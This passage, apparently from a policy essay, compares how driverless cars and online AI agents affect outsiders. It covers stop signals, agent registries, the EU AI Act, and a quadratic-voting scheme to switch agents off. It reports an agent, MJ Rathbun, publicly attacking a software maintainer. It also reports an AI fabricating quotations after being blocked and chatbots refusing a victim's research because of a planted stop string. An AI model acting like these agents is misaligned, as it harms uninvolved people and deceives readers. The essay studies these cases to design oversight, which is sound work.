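| An officer's signal to stop | A blocked account, or a string that halts some models | The site enforces its own block, but an operator can disable the string | A collective decision to cut off computing power (Chandra and colleagues) |
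| Emergency geofencing | robots.txt, or technical blocks | Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and blocks work only on agents the site can recognize | Identifiers that a site can check (Chan and colleagues) |
| A notice of noncompliance | A warning on the account's page, or a complaint to the platform | The platform decides what to do | A deposit that the operator can lose (Chandra and colleagues) |
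| A company's report of an immobilized car | Victims' accounts and public activity histories | Nobody has to report incidents like these four | Activity logs (Chan and colleagues) |

Most of these tools work better if agents identify themselves, but operators have little reason to require it. TomWikiAssist lost its account soon after disclosing what it was, while Perplexity, which left its agent unlabeled, kept its access to Amazon. Sites could reward disclosure by giving labeled agents a separate way in. For example, a software project might accept reports from a labeled agent if a person had checked them and written a short summary. Stenberg already prefers reports that open with a human's brief explanation.

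Identifying an agent's operator is more delicate than identifying the agent. When TomWikiAssist named its alleged operator, Wikipedia's editors could not be sure the name was right, and their rules strictly protect users' real identities. An agent registry modeled on license plates could be a compromise. A passer-by can note a car's plate number without learning who owns it, and the police can look up the owner if something goes wrong. Someone would have to run the registry and decide who may search it.

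A stop signal can also affect the wrong software. Several chatbots refused to help Shambaugh research his own case. Readers of his blog suggested that at least some of them refused because people had posted a string that makes Claude refuse to respond all over the agent's GitHub pages. Unlike an officer's raised hand, which is usually meant for one driver, the string affects any program built on the same model that reads it, including one examining the pages for someone else.

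Blocking can harm people outside the dispute too. Some news organizations have limited the Internet Archive's access to their articles because they fear AI companies will copy the articles from the archive. Bluerasberry and colleagues point out that Wikipedia depends on those archived copies and links to more than 2.6 million of them. Future Wikipedia articles may be harder to check if the archive can't preserve their sources.

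Shambaugh's blog also blocked AI agents, which may have backfired. The technology news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to him and later acknowledged that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot could not open his page and made up plausible quotations instead. The reporter was responsible for checking them, but the example shows that an AI system may continue with its task even when a site blocks it.

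### Where the comparison helps and where it fails

*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) argues that we can learn how people and AI agents will get along from traffic shared by human drivers and driverless cars. It sorts relations between people and agents into six types.

| Type | Example from Lorente and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Passive | An agent filters notifications in the background |
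| Deterministic | An agent makes scheduled backups of email |
| Assistive | An agent summarizes meetings |
| Cooperative | An agent analyzes data while an expert guides it |
| Competitive | A coding agent competes with junior developers |
| Confrontational | An agent deletes online comments against their writers' wishes |

Lorente and colleagues point out that one action can belong to several types at once, depending on whose position we consider. A robotaxi assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver. The agent MJ Rathbun was supposed to assist with open-source software, but its relation with Shambaugh was confrontational. If we ask only whether an agent serves its user well, we miss how it relates to other people.

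The classification is preliminary, and Lorente and colleagues have not tested it on real encounters. They also leave open whose goals should count in classifying an interaction, which is the central question for third parties. The first four types come from a survey of how designers expect people to engage with generative AI, so they suit users better than outsiders. None of the six types fits Stenberg's team well. Many of the reports help curl, and the team isn't competing with whoever sends them, but it still has to do the work they create. "Accommodation work", the term for pedestrians making way for delivery robots, describes the team's work better.

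Stopping has different consequences online. Lorente and colleagues note that designers made driverless cars cautious because the software can't fully understand its surroundings. A cautious car may stop in front of a fire engine, but an agent blocks nobody if it gives up after a maintainer rejects its code. Agents could therefore stop by default whenever someone in charge of a site refuses them. An agent halfway through a task, such as moving a set of files, would need to leave things in order before stopping.

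Refusing is also much easier for a maintainer than for a firefighter. Shambaugh could reject the code without anyone's permission, and no emergency depended on how quickly he decided. A fire crew can't keep a robotaxi off a public street, and has to get past it when it stops there. But refusal protects only the maintainer's own project. It didn't protect Shambaugh's reputation or the other projects that received the agent's code.

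Online platforms also give outsiders better records than they usually have on the road. After a robotaxi blocks a street, the company holds the most useful data. Shambaugh used GitHub's public history to establish when the agent was active, and a Wikipedia editor used it to find out why the stop string might have failed. But these histories don't contain an agent's private instructions. Shambaugh learned what was in MJ Rathbun's personality file only because the agent's operator chose to publish it.

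The biggest difference is who can correct the system. Waymo can change its whole fleet with a software update, and regulators know which company to contact. Agents have many unrelated operators, who can easily copy them and run them under new names. Even if the operator of MJ Rathbun had made that agent polite, no other OpenClaw agent would have changed.

Companies that develop AI models come closest to being able to correct a whole fleet of agents, because many agents use the same few models. Better tools improved the reports curl receives more than any change Stenberg's team made. But a volunteer has no reliable way to get a developer to act, and an operator can switch to another developer's model or run an open model at home. The operator, the developer and the affected website may also be in different countries.

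Most victims hold no public office. San Francisco's fire chief could take her crews' reports to state regulators, but Shambaugh had to rely on his blog. He was also unusually well prepared, and he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He had experimented with agents himself, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and could spend hours that day writing a reply.

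### Could regulators do it instead?

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law that might apply to AI agents acting online. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that the Act suits these agents poorly. Its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company or person involved has a distinct role.

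Several companies supplied the models for the agent MJ Rathbun, other people wrote the OpenClaw software it ran on, and its operator wrote the personality file, which the agent could edit. Each of them could plausibly blame someone else for the agent's attack on Shambaugh. With a robotaxi, by contrast, one company usually holds the permit and answers for the car, even if suppliers built parts of it.

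Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents don't fall into that category, and that the EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent can also start and finish a damaging campaign between two inspections, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that regulators can oversee continuously acting software through periodic checks.

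### Should affected people decide whether an agent runs?

Wikipedia's editors have formal authority over their encyclopedia, but not over agents that leave it. Chandra and colleagues propose a system that would give people authority over the agent itself. Verified participants, but not the agent, would receive a special currency that they could spend on letting the agent run or on stopping it.

The system would count broad support more heavily than large contributions. For each side, it takes the square root of every person's contribution, adds the roots and squares the total:

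S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In this formula, S is one side's effective support and each c is one person's contribution. Suppose five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 units in total, but their effective support is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while the opponent's is 36. If four opponents had instead contributed 9 units each, for the same total of 36, their effective support would have been (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144, and the agent would have had to stop.

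The agent may run only if it stays within limits that safety evaluators have certified, its support reaches a minimum, and its supporters lead its opponents by a set margin. Starting an agent requires a larger margin than keeping it running, so that small changes in opinion don't repeatedly switch it on and off. A larger lead gives the agent more computing power, up to a ceiling that doesn't depend on support. The chips would enforce the decision by requiring a signed license that specifies how much computing the agent may do and expires at the end of the period.

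This would give third parties far more power than a complaint does, but it favors groups over individuals. An agent can seriously harm one person while being mildly useful to many. In the example above, a lone opponent would have to spend more than 100 units to outweigh supporters who spent 20 in total. Shambaugh might well have lost such a vote against people who liked the agent's code. A community that adopted the system would need separate protection for individuals, such as a right to have an agent suspended while someone investigates a personal attack.

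Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a definable community of affected people, reversible effects and results that someone can verify. They exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm because they consider a market inappropriate for it. They also assume that another system can confirm that each participant is a distinct human. An agent that serves one city's residents might meet these conditions, but a shopping agent that can visit any website has no obvious community of affected people.

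Operators also have little reason to let outsiders switch off their agents. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator could require the system, a cooperative could choose it for an agent its members share, or an AI lab could use it internally. They would also limit the liability of operators who stay within the approved terms. None of these measures would affect an anonymous hobbyist whose computer chips aren't built to require a license.

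They don't solve the problem of an agent manipulating the people who vote on it. MJ Rathbun's case suggests how this could happen, since many commenters took its side after reading only its version of events. Barring an agent from holding the currency would stop it from voting, but not from publishing posts aimed at voters.
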